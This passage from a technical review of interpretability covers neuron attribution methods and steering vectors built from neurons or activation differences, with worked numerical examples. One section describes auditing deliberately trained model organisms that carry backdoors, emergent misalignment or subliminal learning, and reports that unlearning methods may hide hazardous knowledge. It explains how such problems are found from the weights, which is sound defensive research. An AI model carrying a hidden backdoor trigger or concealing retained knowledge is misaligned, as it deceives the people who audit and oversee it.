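| SiLU | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | Hold $\sigma(z)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | Hold the attention weights $A_k$ constant |
| Gate times up value | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient |

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The advantage is easiest to see at SiLU's minimum, where $z$ is about −1.28 and the output is −0.28. The true slope there is zero, so input times gradient gives zero instead of −0.28. If $\sigma(z)$ is held fixed at 0.22, the slope is also 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the full −0.28.

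Holding the normalisation divisor fixed makes the gradient estimate more accurate for large activations. If the example neuron from the first section had an activation of 26.4, its true contribution to the logit difference would be 2.70. The ordinary gradient would give an estimate of only 1.13, because it includes the increase in the divisor as the activation grows. With the divisor fixed, the estimate would be 2.27. At the original activation of 2.64, the ordinary gradient is slightly more accurate.

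The half rule corrects for double counting. The gate value and the up value both depend on the residual stream, so if each grows by 1 per cent, their product grows by about 2 per cent. For the example neuron, input times gradient assigns the full activation of 2.64 to each of the two routes, one through the gate and one through the up value. Halving both scores makes them add up to the actual activation. Without the rule, an effect that passed through five MLP layers would count 32 times. Arora and colleagues prove that with the rule, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

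RelP still has problems with some flat regions. A ReLU layer can compute $\min(a, 1)$ as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$. When $a$ is 4, the ReLU outputs zero, so RelP holds the ReLU's multiplier at zero and the neuron again scores zero. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on which tokens a later head attends to.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They compared the scores with the effects of real swaps. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. These swaps replaced the output of a whole MLP layer at one position, so the ordinary gradient would probably have done better on single neurons.

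The benefit also depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked attention heads and MLP layers by several methods, then averaged the faithfulness of different-sized circuits (sets of units that account for a behaviour). On subject-verb agreement, activation times gradient did about as well as integrated gradients and AttnLRP, a method related to RelP. On addition, it scored only 0.14, while the other two scored 1.20 and 1.19. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary gradients and RelP did equally well on average on another benchmark, which scores the connections between such components in Llama 3.1.

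There is some evidence that the better methods agree about individual neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons on a grammatical task in Pythia-1B. The researchers used RelP to choose candidates and then tested them with interventions. All 18 neurons in their final circuit were among the top 35 by either method.

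### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these methods to find out how few neurons a behaviour can depend on. They studied subject-verb agreement in four types of sentence, from simple ones that start with "The parents" to ones that start with "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. For each type, they scored the units in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 contrast pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones. They measured the faithfulness and completeness of these sets on 40 new pairs.

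With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were already a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed this gap and took one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

Earlier results made neurons look much less efficient. In the small model Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same kind of behaviour, whereas about 100 SAE features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues point out that previous comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output instead of the activations before the down-projection, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Their own finding also held in two Gemma 2 models and when they searched without contrasting sentences.

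The neurons found with gradients make sense for the task. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers, and several responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. One was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, most of the important neurons were in the last few layers and had more to do with the form of the verb. This suggests that the model records early whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose a verb later.

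They also used RelP to estimate how much each neuron affects another. The 1,000 neurons with the highest scores had up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and keeping a tenth of these gave a faithfulness of over 0.8. A full account of how the neurons interact is much larger than a list of the 200 neurons that may be enough for the behaviour.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied a question that requires two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced these steps in one of their own models, using learned features instead of neurons. Arora's group wanted to know whether they could find the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

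This time they had no contrasting prompt, so they compared each activation with zero. They measured the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of it. They also manually removed 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions, which left 257. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

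| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | The word "state" and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", and "Austin" |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name a different state's capital. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, so either the model does not depend on those neurons for this question or their description is wrong.

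The strongest result concerns one neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a similar role across many questions, which is more convincing evidence than an effect on the Dallas prompt alone.

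The evidence for the six groups is weaker. The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and they chose a scaling factor for each group separately. The experiments show that these neurons can change the answer in the expected way, but the other 234 may contribute just as much to the answer.

In another experiment, attribution scores revealed a role that was missing from the neurons' descriptions. Arora and colleagues gave the same model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose scores differed when the sum ended in that digit. One neuron scored higher on sums ending in 1 than on other sums in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. Its automatic description was about the word "and" before a list.

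For every digit, the researchers found a neuron that was right in at least 93 per cent of comparisons. As a check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, 7 or 9, which ordinary decimal addition does not require. The best of these scored close to chance, so the neurons for the last digit are unlikely to be an accident of searching through so many candidates.

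### What the scores depend on

A neuron's attribution score depends first on which output the researcher measures. Dai and colleagues used the probability of the correct word, which barely changes when the model is already certain. If the probability is 0.5, raising the word's logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025, but if it is 0.999, the same change adds only about 0.0001. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits avoids this problem, but a neuron that promotes both tokens equally scores zero. Measuring the sum of the five highest logits would give a high score to a neuron that raised every logit equally, even though this would not change any probability.

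The baseline can matter just as much. Neuron D in the previous section's table, which promotes "Le" on both kinds of prompt, scores only 0.25 with the English prompts as the baseline but 3.0 with a baseline of zero. A contrasting prompt is better for finding out why the model chose "Le" over "The", because a zero baseline also picks up neurons that help produce any article. A zero baseline also gives full credit to neurons that are always active, which is probably why Arora and colleagues had to remove 12 of them by hand.

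Researchers must also decide which token positions to search. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up from Arora's group, measured how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the next token in ordinary text. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at a position before the last token more than half the time. Many comparisons of activations cover only the last token and would miss these neurons.

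A less obvious choice is whether to let the gradient pass through later MLP layers. If it does, an early neuron and a later neuron that passes on its effect both get credit for the same change in the output, but if it doesn't, the early neuron may score too low. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* does not let the gradient through, and acknowledges that neither choice is neutral.

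### Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

These experiments mostly measured the choice of a single token. A long answer's tone, style and language develop over many tokens, and Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

The simplest way to extend this to a finished text is to add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens and compute the gradient of the total, which still takes only one backward pass. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) extends integrated gradients to answers of several tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages scores over the steps of a generated text, although it scores the words of the prompt rather than neurons.

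Summing log-probabilities over tokens can hide the neurons that matter most. Suppose a neuron raises the probability that an answer begins with "Unfortunately" from 10 to 60 per cent, and this word sets the tone for the rest of the answer. That adds about 1.8 to the log-probability of the text. A neuron unrelated to tone that adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each of 200 tokens adds 2.0 in total, so it ranks higher.

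The words that a model has already written also influence the next ones. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Le chien est noir" ("The dog is black"). When the researchers asked which words explained "noir", most of the credit went to "Le chien est", which the model had just written. Neurons probably have the same problem. After three French words, the model will almost certainly continue in French, so the gradient at "noir" may be of little help in finding the neurons that made it choose French at the start.

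Researchers also cannot compute gradients through the choice of a token, because the model selects one token or another with nothing in between. In the "Unfortunately" example, they can use a fixed text to measure how the neuron affects the probability of that word, but the fixed text does not include what the model would have written after a different opening.

Gradient scores are therefore most useful for longer behaviour when an early token largely decides the rest. For language switching, that token may be the first word of the answer. The experiments on tool misuse in a Qwen model are also encouraging, because neurons with high estimated contributions did control whether the model called nonexistent tools. That behaviour probably depends on a few tokens, such as the tool's name. When no such token is decisive, as with a gradual change in style, the scores can still help identify neurons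 to test, but the test has to include generating whole texts with those neurons changed.

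## Steering with the output vectors of chosen neurons

A researcher can turn a set of neurons into a steering vector by deciding how much to change each neuron's activation. The conversion is simple arithmetic and needs no training. It is harder to choose which neurons to use, how much to change them, and where in the model to add the vector.

### From a set of neurons to one vector

Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in an MLP layer and $w_j$ its output vector. If a researcher changes the activation of each neuron in a set $S$ by an amount $\delta_j$, the layer's output becomes

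$$\sum_{j} a_j w_j + v, \qquad v = \sum_{j\in S}\delta_j w_j.$$

The vector $v$ is a steering vector. In most models, adding it to the residual stream just after the layer has exactly the same effect as changing the neurons. This is because neurons in the same layer take no input from one another, so changing one leaves the others' activations unchanged.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the two chosen neurons have output vectors (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4, 0.1). Raising the first activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 gives

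$$v = 2\,(0.3, -0.1, 0.2) - 1\,(-0.1, 0.4, 0.1) = (0.7, -0.6, 0.3).$$

Suppose also that this is the last layer, that the stream is (4, 4, −4), and that the unembedding vectors are again (1, 0, 1) for "is" and (0, 1, 0) for "are". Before the final normalisation, "is" scores 0 and "are" scores 4. Adding $v$ changes the scores to 1.0 and 3.4, so "are" still scores higher. With a steering strength of 3, the scores are 3.0 and 2.2, so "is" scores higher. The normalisation divides both scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their order.

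The sign of each change matters as much as its size. The "John" neuron, for example, promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so a researcher who wants to make "John" more likely has to subtract the neuron's output vector.

The simplest way to set the amounts is to change every chosen neuron equally, but neurons with long output vectors then contribute more to $v$. Another option is to change each neuron by its mean activation on texts with the behaviour minus its mean activation on texts without it. Doing this for every neuron in the layer makes $v$ exactly the difference vector for the layer's output. Selecting neurons therefore keeps some terms of the sum that gives this vector and drops the rest, such as those of neurons that have no effect on the behaviour.

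A steering vector does not determine a unique set of neurons. A layer usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, so infinitely many combinations of activation changes add up to the same vector. A vector that makes the model write French could be a weighted sum of the output vectors of neurons that normally have nothing to do with French.

Adding two steering vectors also doesn't always combine their effects. Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked well for one task, but their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt designed the training to produce this result, so it may be rare among ordinary neurons. Still, a researcher who combines two neurons that work separately needs to test the combination.

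### Scaling, fixing or adding

The derivation covers any change in activation, whether the amounts $\delta_j$ are the same at every token or vary from token to token. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 3, 5 and −1 on four tokens. The table shows how much of the neuron's output vector each of three interventions adds to the stream.

| Normal activation | Double the activation | Fix it at 3 | Add 3 everywhere |
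|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| −1 | −1 | +4 | +3 |

Doubling the activation strengthens whatever the neuron already contributes, including its push in the opposite direction on the last token. Fixing the activation at 3 weakens the neuron on the token where it was most active. Only the third method adds the same vector at every token.

Scaling a neuron's activation has the most effect on tokens where the neuron is already strongly active. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so doubling such a neuron's activation would change little on most tokens. Adding a large constant would add the neuron's output vector at every token, including many where later layers rarely receive it. Scaling therefore suits corrections to something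 the model already does in the right places, such as subject-verb agreement. Adding a constant suits a tone or language that the whole answer should have, and it also works when the neuron would otherwise be inactive.

A researcher can make either change permanent by editing the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by 2 doubles the neuron's contribution, and adding $v$ to the layer as a bias (a vector that does not depend on the input) applies it at every token.

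There are also methods between the two, which add a fixed vector by an amount that depends on the context. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations and $W$ its down-projection matrix, adding the matrix $vs^{\top}$ to $W$ gives

$$(W + vs^{\top})\,a = Wa + (s\cdot a)\,v.$$

The layer then adds $v$ with a strength of $s \cdot a$. According to ZhiW, GPT-6 Astra's edit of the small Qwen model was equivalent to this kind of steering, with a strength that depended linearly on the current activations. Training a "sensing vector" to set the strength, without changing the direction, improved the edit further. This suggests that when the vector is added can matter as well as its direction. A gated neuron can be more selective than a linear rule because its gate can keep the strength near zero over a wide range of inputs.

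Different neurons may also need different amounts of scaling. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) tested this in two models that handle images and text, on tasks such as answering questions about a picture and reading the words in it. Its method, HONES, learns a separate scaling factor for each of a small group of neurons. HONES did better than both the best single factor for the whole group and steering random neurons. The learned factors also improved results on other datasets for the same tasks without further training. However, some of the advantage over a single factor may come from having more numbers to fit to the task.

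### Where the vector enters the model

A neuron's output vector belongs after its MLP layer. If a researcher adds it to the layer's input instead, the push has to pass through the gates of that layer. *pre MLP steering* gives a formula for the resulting change in the layer's output. For a single neuron with gate value $g$ and up value $u$, a small push $\Delta$ changes the activation by about

$$\phi'(g)\,u\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot\Delta) + \phi(g)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot\Delta),$$

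where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity and $\phi'$ its slope. Suppose $\phi$ is SiLU, $u$ is 1.5, and both dot products are 0.1. With a gate value of 2, the activation rises by about 0.34. With a gate value of −6, the nonlinearity and its slope are both almost zero, and the activation changes by only about −0.003. In a Gemma model that had responded poorly to steering before the MLP, steering after it worked again, especially in the middle layers.

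Changing a neuron can also have a different effect from adding its output vector to the stream if the model normalises the MLP's output first, as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do. Suppose the MLP's output is (3, 0, 0) and all gains are 1. RMSNorm turns this into (1.73, 0, 0). If a neuron adds (0, 4, 0) before normalisation, the output becomes (3, 4, 0), which RMSNorm turns into (1.04, 1.39, 0). The neuron has increased the second coordinate, but it has also shrunk the other neurons' contribution to the first.

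In this example, the second coordinate cannot exceed 1.73, however large the activation becomes. Adding a vector to the stream after the normalisation avoids this limit and leaves the other neurons' contributions unchanged. To keep the neuron's usual direction, one must first multiply each coordinate of its output vector by the corresponding gain.

Steering neurons in several layers requires one vector per layer, and changes in earlier layers affect later ones. Suppose neuron B is in a later layer than neuron A, and raising A increases B's activation from 1 to 1.5. If A were unchanged, adding 2 to B, tripling it, or fixing it at 3 would all give 3. With A raised, adding 2 gives 3.5 and tripling gives 4.5, while fixing B at 3 removes A's influence on it.

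One could instead add all the output vectors at a single layer. Shone and Dunlap found that output vectors change little in meaning between most layers, so this may work as an approximation. But adding the vectors at B's layer leaves out the effect that the layers between A and B would have had on A's output, and adding them at A's layer sends B's output through layers it normally never reaches.

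### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

Steering with an SAE requires training it first, and most steering vectors need examples of the target behaviour. In the second part of their work on neurons, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether they could steer a model using its own neurons, without training or examples.

They chose neurons using three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automated description of those passages, and the words that the J-lens links to its output vector. Either an AI agent running Claude reviewed this information and picked the neurons, or a simple similarity search picked those that best matched the target.

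Selecting neurons by both their input and output sides addresses a weakness of selecting them by activation alone, because the J-lens gives some indication of a neuron's effect before any steering experiment. Searching the J-lens results could also find neurons whose descriptions leave out what they promote, such as the "John" neuron.

In open-weight models, the output vectors of the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons may compare less well at detection partly because a classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of neurons, whereas steering needs only one direction that later layers respond to.

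The steering result supports looking at neurons first, because a researcher with no examples of a behaviour can still get a usable vector. Someone has to collect activating passages and descriptions for hundreds of thousands of neurons beforehand, but can reuse them for many behaviours. The agent also has to supply knowledge that would otherwise come from labelled examples. For instance, it has to recognise that a neuron for "ahoy" and "matey" might help a model write like a pirate.

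### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Neurons are also more useful than SAE features for studying what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the tuned model corresponds to the neuron at the same position in the base model. Features from two SAEs trained separately on the two models would not line up this way.

If fine-tuning changes a neuron's activation on some text from $a$ to $a'$ and its output vector from $w$ to $w'$, its contribution changes by

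$$a'w' - aw = (a'-a)\,w + a'\,(w'-w).$$

The first term is large when fine-tuning changes how strongly the neuron activates, and the second is large when it changes the neuron's output vector. Suppose a base model has a neuron that promotes French words, and someone fine-tunes the model to answer in French whenever a prompt mentions harvests. If the neuron's activation on those prompts rises from 0.5 to 3 and its output vector stays the same, fine-tuning has added 2.5 times that vector. A researcher could then subtract this addition to see whether the model goes back to answering in English.

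Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in this way in "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular problem. They covered three kinds:

- **Backdoors**, where the model behaves differently when a certain trigger appears in the prompt.
- **Emergent misalignment**, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in unrelated situations.
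- **Subliminal learning**, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem to have nothing to do with it.

They used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had after pretraining. If so, an auditor can still use descriptions of the base model's neurons to look up what the affected neurons do after fine-tuning. They also built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. These methods are particularly useful for backdoors, because an auditor who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour in the model's answers.

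A neuron's activation can change even when the neuron is not the source of the behaviour. The French neuron, for example, may fire more only because fine-tuning changed an earlier neuron that detects harvests. Measuring the change in the French neuron's gate and up vectors helps to show whether the neuron itself changed, as does copying its new weights into the base model. Model organisms are also easier to audit than most real models, because their makers usually train them for one behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many things at once.

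In a separate case study, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of them appear to hide it instead.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

One can also push every neuron and see what happens, instead of choosing neurons for a behaviour. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 12,288) up and then down, one at a time, while the model answered "Who are you?". Without a push, the model introduces itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud.

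To push neuron $n$ in layer $L$, they added a multiple $c$ of its output vector to the stream after that layer:

$$r \leftarrow r + c\,w_n, \qquad c = \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{R_L}{\lVert w_n\rVert}.$$

Here $R_L$ is the median length of the stream vector over the prompt's tokens, excluding the first. Dividing by the length of the output vector makes the push the same length for every neuron in a layer. They started with $\alpha = 1.25$ and, if the reply was incoherent, tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5, keeping the reply from the largest $\alpha$ that gave coherent text.

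Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories and rated how coherent and weird they were. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for instance, produced "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

These pushes are very strong. If the output vector is at right angles to a stream vector of median length, a push with $\alpha = 1.25$ makes the stream 1.6 times as long, and the cosine between the result and the output vector is 0.78. The neuron's direction then outweighs everything the model has computed so far. The project generated 1,891,603 replies, including retries. Each neuron had at most three retries in each direction, so at least 38 per cent of the first attempts must have been incoherent.

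The library therefore shows what the model outputs when a neuron's output vector dominates the residual stream, but not whether neuron 271 is related to smallpox at its normal activations, or whether the model uses it to determine its stated identity. Random vectors of the same length might also produce some strange identities, but the library's method does not include that comparison. The final strength also varies between neurons, so ranking them by how much they changed the reply would not be fair.

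The creators also note that they used only one prompt, that a neuron may act differently on others, and that no human has checked the labels. When steering is strong, about a third of the replies change if the same prompt is run in a batch with different prompts. Batching can slightly alter rounding, which can change a token when two candidates have nearly equal scores. Clear personas were more stable. The creators reran 580 of them in three batch arrangements, and 536 reproduced.

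The library is still useful for finding candidate neurons. Someone who wants a model to adopt a certain character can search the replies for a similar character, take the neurons that produced it, and test their output vectors on other prompts at lower strengths.

### A set of neurons for emotion and rhetoric

A style or an emotion probably involves many neurons, so a single output vector may capture only part of it. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They covered six emotions, including happiness and fear, and four rhetorical devices: metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm.

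They selected neurons by entropy, much as Tang's team had done for languages, and kept the most selective 1 per cent for emotions and for rhetorical devices. These neurons were most active after the 25th of the model's 32 layers.

To steer towards an emotion, they added to each neuron's activation a multiple $\beta$ of its average activation on sentences with that emotion, $\bar a_j$. In each layer, this is the same as adding the steering vector

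$$v = \beta\sum_{j\in S}\bar a_j\,w_j.$$

This vector is $\beta$ times the chosen neurons' average contribution when the emotion is present. The output vector of a neuron with an average activation of 4 therefore gets forty times the weight of one with an average activation of 0.1.

Steering made the model classify more sentences as having the target emotion or device in every category. But the researchers measured only how the model labelled existing sentences. Since many of the neurons are in late layers, their output vectors may only promote the label, such as the word "happiness", without making the model write more cheerfully.

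To test whether the model needs these neurons, Zheng and colleagues set them to zero, but accuracy rose in eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.7 points for humour. They suggest that other groups of neurons compensated, which could explain why accuracy did not fall but less obviously explains why it rose. The neurons may instead have been pushing the model towards their label on too many sentences, so setting them to zero prevented mistakes.

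They then developed an "adaptive" method that ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and other sentences, takes the top 10 per cent, and weakens them without removing them. If accuracy does not fall, the method selects neurons more strictly and weakens them more. With these settings, accuracy fell in all ten categories, by 4.3 to 14.3 points, and by similar amounts on five other datasets.

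The researchers adjusted the method on data that was not used in the final test, so the falls in accuracy are not an accident of the test sentences. But a procedure that keeps increasing the damage until accuracy drops would probably succeed with many sets of neurons. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to random neurons.

The team also tried to improve emotion recognition with rhetoric. They increased the activations of the emotion neurons in proportion to the average activations recorded on metaphorical, hyperbolic, humorous or sarcastic sentences. Metaphor helped most with recognising fear, and hyperbole helped with every emotion, while humour made happiness and surprise harder to recognise. Some of the benefit may come simply from amplifying the emotion neurons. Boosting them by the same amount using activations from plain sentences would show how much the rhetoric adds.

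## Building steering vectors from activation differences

Most published steering vectors come from differences in a model's activations between two sets of texts, not from chosen neurons. Building one this way requires no gradients or training.

### The recipe

The basic version has five steps:

1. Write contrast pairs for the behaviour.
2. Run the model on each text and record the residual stream at one layer and one token, usually the last.
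3. Average the recorded vectors separately for the two kinds of text.
4. Subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it.
5. While the model writes new text, multiply the result by a steering strength and add it to the stream at the same layer.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and the behaviour is a cheerful tone. Each pair describes one event, such as a train journey, first cheerfully and then gloomily.

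| Pair | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, −1, 1) |
| Mean | (3, 1.67, 1.33) | (1, 1.67, 1.33) | (2, 0, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, 0, 0). If the stream is (0, 2, 1) when the model writes something new, adding the vector with a strength of 1.5 changes the stream to (3, 2, 1).

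Adding this vector at a strength of 1 moves the average gloomy state to the average cheerful one. Some researchers first rescale the vector to length 1, so a strength of 1 no longer produces that shift. This is one reason why strengths from different papers are hard to compare.

### From one pair to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without averaging. They padded the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens, then subtracted one prompt's residual stream from the other's at each position. Two six-token prompts therefore gave six vectors, each of which they added to a different position in the user's prompt. The vectors affected the model's new text only through attention to those positions.

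Much of this work used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. On OPT, a 2022 model, steering lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but also made the text less fluent. These results showed that a vector from two short prompts could change the topic and tone of a model's text, but they are weak evidence of how well the method works on current models.

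*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the version that most later work builds on. It averages activation differences over hundreds of pairs of prompts that differ by a single token. The researchers add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

Averaging helps because two texts always differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. In the cheerful example, the second pair alone gives (1, 1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the average. The problem can be much worse in a real model. Suppose the true difference has length 2, and each pair adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 4,096 coordinates. The noise from one pair then has a length of about 6.4, so the vector from that pair has a cosine of only 0.30 with the true direction. Averaging 400 pairs reduces the noise to 0.32 and raises the cosine to 0.99.

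Averaging over more pairs cannot remove an unintended difference that all the pairs share, such as a difference in length or politeness.

Sometimes very few examples are enough. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models away from doubting their own work. One direction came from eight places in a single solution to a school-level maths problem. At 14 test points from much harder competition problems, it cut the share of continuations that started with doubt from 88.4 to 6.2 per cent. Scaling every difference to the same length before averaging gave almost the same direction as a plain average, with a cosine above 0.999 between them. In a separate check, a random direction of the same magnitude barely changed the length of the model's answers. The researchers tried only one such solution, though, and others may work less well.

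### Subtracting a general average

Some behaviours have no obvious opposite. For example, fantasy stories are easy to collect, but it is hard to decide what the "non-fantasy" version of each one should be. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) replaces the opposite texts with a sample of general text.

One might think that the average activation vector on the fantasy stories would be enough on its own. It isn't, because a model's activations usually share a large offset, whatever the text. Jorgensen and colleagues write the stream on the $i$-th example as

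$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + n_i,$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behaviour, $\alpha_i$ is its strength in that example, $b$ is the common offset and $n_i$ is everything else. Over many examples, the last term should average out to zero. The mean is then about $\bar\alpha f + b$, and subtracting the mean on general text removes $b$.

Suppose the behaviour contributes (2, 0, 0) and the offset is (0, 50, 0). The mean on the fantasy stories is then (2, 50, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the behaviour's direction. Steering with this mean would push the activations almost entirely along the offset.

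The same problem occurs in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed towards the same words, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector towards "victorious".

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested "function vectors", which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of a country, without examples in the prompt. At one layer of GPT-J, the subtraction raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and translation into French, and accuracy did not improve at some layers.

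Ordinary contrast pairs cancel the offset and anything else the two sides share, since these are in both averages. If the general text is mostly news and web pages, the fantasy vector will contain whatever distinguishes stories from web pages, as well as what distinguishes fantasy from other stories. Comparing fantasy with other genres instead would remove the features common to all stories.

### Principal components and attention heads

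Representation engineering, a group of methods that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, includes a version that replaces the average difference with the first principal component of the differences. This is the unit vector $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_i (p\cdot d_i)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$. For the three cheerful pairs, it is (0.98, −0.17, 0.09), close to the direction of the average. Squaring gives more influence to pairs with large differences, which is useful if those pairs show the behaviour most clearly and harmful if they are outliers.

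Standard software for principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of the data, which here removes the shared difference that the researcher is looking for. The first component of the same three differences is then (0.63, −0.63, 0.46), the direction in which the pairs disagree most. Reversing the order of subtraction within a random half of the pairs avoids this problem because it brings the mean close to zero. A principal component also has no natural sign or length, so the researcher has to check which direction along it corresponds to cheerfulness.

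Inference-time intervention, by Li and colleagues (2023), adds vectors to selected attention heads instead of the whole stream. As Turner and colleagues describe it, Li's team trained probes to find heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then steered those heads at every position. If head $h$ multiplies its result by an output matrix $O_h$ before adding it to the stream, then adding $\theta_h$ to the head's result adds $O_h\theta_h$ to the stream. Steering several heads in one layer is therefore the same as adding one residual-stream vector,

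$$v = \sum_h O_h\theta_h.$$

Using only selected heads leaves out differences that reached the residual stream in other ways, which could make the vector cleaner. But Wang and Veitch found that trained edits to random heads often worked just as well, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from which heads a method selects.

### Which neurons make up a difference vector

For a single MLP layer's output, the difference vector is a sum over neurons. The residual stream is itself the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs, so its difference vector after layer $\ell$ is a longer sum:

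$$v = \Delta e + \sum_{k\le\ell}\Delta\text{attn}^{(k)} + \sum_{k\le\ell}\sum_j d_j^{(k)}\,w_j^{(k)}.$$

Here $d_j^{(k)}$ is the difference in mean activation for neuron $j$ in layer $k$, $w_j^{(k)}$ is its output vector, and the other two terms are the mean differences in the embedding and the attention outputs. The differences are all measured at the token where the researcher recorded the stream. The equation is exact despite the nonlinearities inside each layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream. In models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it, each neuron's term must also include the normalisation factor for each text.

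A neuron's share of the vector is the part of its contribution that points along $v$:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{d_j\,(w_j\cdot v)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The shares of all the terms add up to 1. Suppose the cheerful vector (2, 0, 0) breaks down as follows.

| Source | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron P: 4 × (0.3, 0.2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8, 0) | 60% |
| Neuron Q: −2 × (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.6, −0.2) | 20% |
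| All other neurons | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 5% |
| Attention | (0.3, −0.1, 0.3) | 15% |
| Embedding | (0, 0, 0) | 0% |

Neurons P and Q together contribute (1.6, 0.2, −0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the full vector. A researcher could steer with these two neurons alone and change the activations in nearly the same direction.

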